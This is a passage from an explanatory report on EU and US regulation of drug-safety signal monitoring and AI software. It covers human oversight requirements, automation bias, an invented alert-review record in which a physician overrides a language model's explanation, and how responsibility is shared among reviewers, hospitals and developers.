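According to the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, the monitoring rule took effect on 12 August 2025 and most of the other changes on 12 February 2026. Previously, only companies with medicines on a pilot list had to search EudraVigilance for signals. They also had to notify regulators separately of any signal they had validated, meaning they had judged the evidence strong enough to justify further analysis. Few of those notifications led to action, and companies no longer send them.

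EMA's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026) explains that companies now handle signals through their own process and act on them through existing routes, such as applying to change the product information. Their written procedures should describe how they monitor EudraVigilance and combine it with other data. A company can choose the step at which it first uses the database, but EMA expects it to use the data when validating and evaluating signals. If software chooses which drug-event pairs people see, the procedure should also cover what happens to the rest.

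National authorities and EMA also monitor the database. When one of them validates a signal that needs further analysis, the responsible authority has 30 days from receipt to confirm it. If the authority doesn't confirm the signal and a new one about the same medicine follows, the law requires special attention to the earlier signal. A record of why the authority didn't confirm it makes this much easier.

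EMA's safety committee then assesses the signal and recommends what to do, as EMA's *Signal management* page explains. Companies are expected to follow these recommendations. EMA also keeps a list of designated medical events, which are serious conditions that medicines often cause. Its staff and the member states use it to pick out reports that deserve special attention regardless of their statistical score.

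Companies often pay contractors for drug-safety work. The contract must set out each side's responsibilities, and the contractor must accept audits by the company and inspections by the authorities. The contractor can't subcontract the work without the company's written consent. A vendor that screens reports for a company probably counts as a contractor, while one that only sells the screening program may not.

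People not directly involved in the work must carry out the company's audits. The master file that describes the company's safety system must also include any major or critical departure from its procedures, the effects, and how the company dealt with it. For example, if a program marked serious reports as non-serious for a month, the company might have to keep an entry about the error in the file until it had resolved the problem. The law doesn't require the entry to stay there afterwards, so a company that wants to learn from old mistakes needs a separate record.

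EMA's guidance has taken longer to change than the law. *Update on the EU-Good Pharmacovigilance Practices (EU-GVP)* (Bahri, 2025) lists a revision of Module IX, the chapter on signals, as planned for the second quarter of 2026 without public consultation. In July 2026, EMA still said the changes would follow, and in late August its *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* page described the revisions required by the new regulation as upcoming, without listing the modules. Anyone using the older version of Module IX therefore has to check it against the regulation, which takes precedence.

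A larger reform of EU medicines law will take longer. The EU published the new laws on 3 December 2026. They enter into force on 23 December and start to apply in December 2028, according to HealthStat.gr's *Δημοσιεύτηκε η νέα φαρμακευτική νομοθεσία στην Ευρώπη* (2026). Some measures start earlier, but most existing rules continue until then, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU Pharma Package* (2026).

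### Guidance on AI in drug safety

EMA's 2024 reflection paper on AI allows companies some flexibility in pharmacovigilance, including the use of models that keep learning from new reports. But the company remains responsible for validating each model, monitoring it and documenting its performance, even if it bought the model from a vendor.

If a major or supporting process has no human oversight, CIOMS recommends that the organisation justify this with a risk assessment and have measures in place to reduce the risks. CIOMS is a non-governmental body, and the regulators who helped write the guidance did not commit their agencies to it. The CIOMS working group also lists documents that an organisation should keep. The table applies this list to hypothetical software that merges duplicate reports.

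| Document | Example |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A wrong merge could hide a case from the signal count, but staff can restore both reports |
| Test plan and results | Limit: 2% of merges wrong. Result: 27 wrong in 3,000 (0.9%) |
| Safeguards and level of review | Staff confirm every merge for three months, then check 200 at random each month. Full review returns if more than 2% are wrong |
| Plan for reassessment | Every six months and after each software update |
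| Continuity plan | If the software fails, assessors search for duplicates by hand before closing a signal |

*CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance* (Durand, 2025) presented a grid for organising such records. The grid covers seven principles, including human oversight and data privacy, at each of five stages from the first specifications to routine use.

Canada's government requires its departments to complete a scored questionnaire before they use an automated decision system. CIOMS reports that it has 65 questions on risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 on safeguards, worth up to 75. The result places the system at one of four impact levels. Scoring makes projects easier to compare, but it depends on honest answers from people who may want their project to go ahead.

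In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI models that produce evidence for regulatory decisions about medicines. Under the draft, a company would state the question a model will help to answer, then describe how people will use the output alongside other evidence. The company would then rate the risk, plan tests to match it, run them, record the results and decide whether the model is good enough for that use. The guidance was still a draft when CIOMS described it later that year. Even a final version would be a recommendation, and companies could use a different approach.

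In January 2026, EMA and the FDA published ten joint principles for using AI to develop and monitor medicines. The principles include a clear context of use, documented data and continued monitoring of the model. They are voluntary and general, and don't specify how many outputs a company should check or how many errors it should accept.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, a binding regulation from 2024, is the main European rule on human review for software used in patient care. It applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

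Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing the system can remain aware of automation bias, the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", particularly when the output informs a human decision. Most safety alerts inform such decisions. But awareness may not be enough, since faulty recommendations misled the doctors in the Pakistani trial even after their course on AI.

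Article 26 also requires the hospital or other organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work. The organisation must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A patient may complain later than that, so a hospital has good reason to keep its review records longer.

A sepsis program is normally high-risk if it is a medical device that an independent body must assess before sale. European device law requires this assessment for most software that guides diagnosis or treatment. The Act also lists some high-risk uses, including the triage of emergency patients. Software that only screens databases of drug reports usually falls into neither group, but CIOMS advises companies to assess each system individually, with legal advice if necessary.

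An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 gave hospitals and developers more time to prepare for the Act's high-risk duties, The National Law Review reported that month. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists directly, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### The US line between devices and decision support

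US law takes a different approach, in which the clinician's ability to check the software helps to decide whether it is a medical device at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the patient.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as the patient's record or clinical guidelines.
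- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in guidance revised in January 2026. A warning that two medicines interact is usually not regulated as a device, since the doctor can look up the interaction. A program that analyses a patient's measurements and sounds an alarm for sepsis is generally a device. The FDA also considers urgency, because a clinician who must act at once may not have time to review the basis for a warning.

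Under the revised guidance, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules for some software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The four conditions are law, while the guidance states the agency's current interpretation and enforcement policy.

Software outside device regulation is not necessarily safer, because the fourth condition concerns whether clinicians can review a recommendation. They may still review it badly, as the health workers in Kano did.

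### A completed review record

These laws and guidelines leave organisations to design their own form for reviewing a single alert. The invented record below concerns the woman whose haemoglobin dropped after her hip replacement. A rule flagged the drop, and a language model then proposed an explanation.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alert | No. 1148, 4 November 2026. Haemoglobin fell from 128 to 89 g/L in two days |
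| Software | Trigger rule 3.2 (fall of more than 25%); language model 1.4 with instructions dated 1 October |
| AI output | No harm from care; expected blood loss from surgery. Confidence 91% |
| Passages the AI cited | Two blood results and the operation note |
| Reviewer | Physician 07, who may reject the output without anyone's approval |
| Evidence seen first | Blood results; doctor's entry of 4 November on a bleeding stomach ulcer; order for two units of blood |
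| First judgement, before seeing the AI output | Harm, cause uncertain |
| Evidence seen afterwards | Operation note; nurse's entry of 3 November on black stools; drug chart showing an anti-inflammatory painkiller and a blood thinner |
| Missing evidence | No information on stomach symptoms before admission |
| Final judgement | Harm, probably from the two medicines; temporary, but needed a transfusion |
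| Reason for override | The AI did not cite the ulcer, the black stools or the drug chart. Expected surgical blood loss does not explain them |
| Time spent | 14 minutes, 16 November 2026 |
| Follow-up | Physician reports the suspected reaction to the national centre by 18 November. Pharmacist reviews the ward's use of the two medicines by 30 November. Auditor checks 50 other records that model 1.4 explained as surgical blood loss |

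The first judgement shows that the reviewer had found harm before seeing the AI's answer. If the reviewer then changed it to "no harm", an auditor would know to look for automation bias. The software should lock the first judgement before it displays the AI output, because otherwise a busy reviewer could fill in both fields afterwards.

Recording the versions lets the hospital look for the same mistake in other patients. The lists of evidence help explain a wrong decision, since they can show whether the reviewer ignored an important note or never had access to it. In this case, the missing history is one reason the final judgement is "probably".

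A nurse responding to a sepsis warning can't fill in a long form. The software can record when the warning appeared, who received it and whether they opened it. The nurse can then add the action taken and a short reason. Penda's clinics lacked such a record when an infant with low oxygen died.

Even in chart review, one extra minute of writing for each of the 5,750 flags in the hospital example would add 96 hours, a fifth of the time needed to review them. Software can fill in most fields, and the hospital can ask for written reasons only when a reviewer overrides the AI and in a random sample of agreements. The sample is needed because agreeing with the AI would otherwise be the quickest way to finish a case.

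### Whether a named reviewer has control

The record identifies the person who made the decision, but that person may not have had much control over it. Julia Adler-Milstein, Donald Redelmeier and Robert Wachter made this objection in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (2024). They argued that people find it hard to stay alert while watching a system that is usually right, so health systems rely too heavily on clinicians to notice AI mistakes.

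In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, described the person nearest the machine as a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator may absorb the blame for a failure they could hardly have prevented, which protects the organisation and the technology company.

The main argument for naming a reviewer is that otherwise the vendor, the hospital and the doctor may each assume that someone else has checked the alert. A named person also knows that they may have to explain the decision, which can make them more careful. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability has this effect in a simulated flight task. Participants made fewer automation errors when held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance,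 but not when held accountable for other parts of the task.

That experiment is good evidence that accountability can improve attention, but it can't show that accountability makes up for too little time. If the hospital gives its reviewer 100 hours to check the 5,750 flags, each flag gets about 63 seconds instead of the five minutes assumed earlier. The reviewer can sign every decision, but nobody can read a drug chart, the nursing notes and an operation report in that time. The manager who set the 100 hours has more control over the number of missed injuries than the reviewer does.

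CIOMS accepts that human review alone does not guarantee accurate output. It wants drug-safety staff to have the power to challenge the software, but also to stay open to unexpected outputs that may prove correct. To counter automation bias, it suggests giving reviewers simulated false positives in a training environment, citing Adler-Milstein and her colleagues. However, training can't make up for a lack of time or authority.

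The AI Act gives separate duties to developers and to the organisations that use their systems, so the reviewer does not bear all the legal responsibility. The EU's revised product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. If a defect in the software injures a patient, the developer can't reduce its liability to the patient because a doctor's mistake also contributed. The doctor may still be liable under national law.

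If the reviewer of alert 1148 had accepted the AI's explanation and closed the case, responsibility for the mistake would depend on the conditions of the review. A reviewer who had 20 minutes and could open the drug chart with one click would share responsibility. The hospital would bear most of it if it allowed one minute and the screen showed only the passages the AI had cited. The signature would be the same in both cases, so the record also has to include how long the reviewer had and what they could open.
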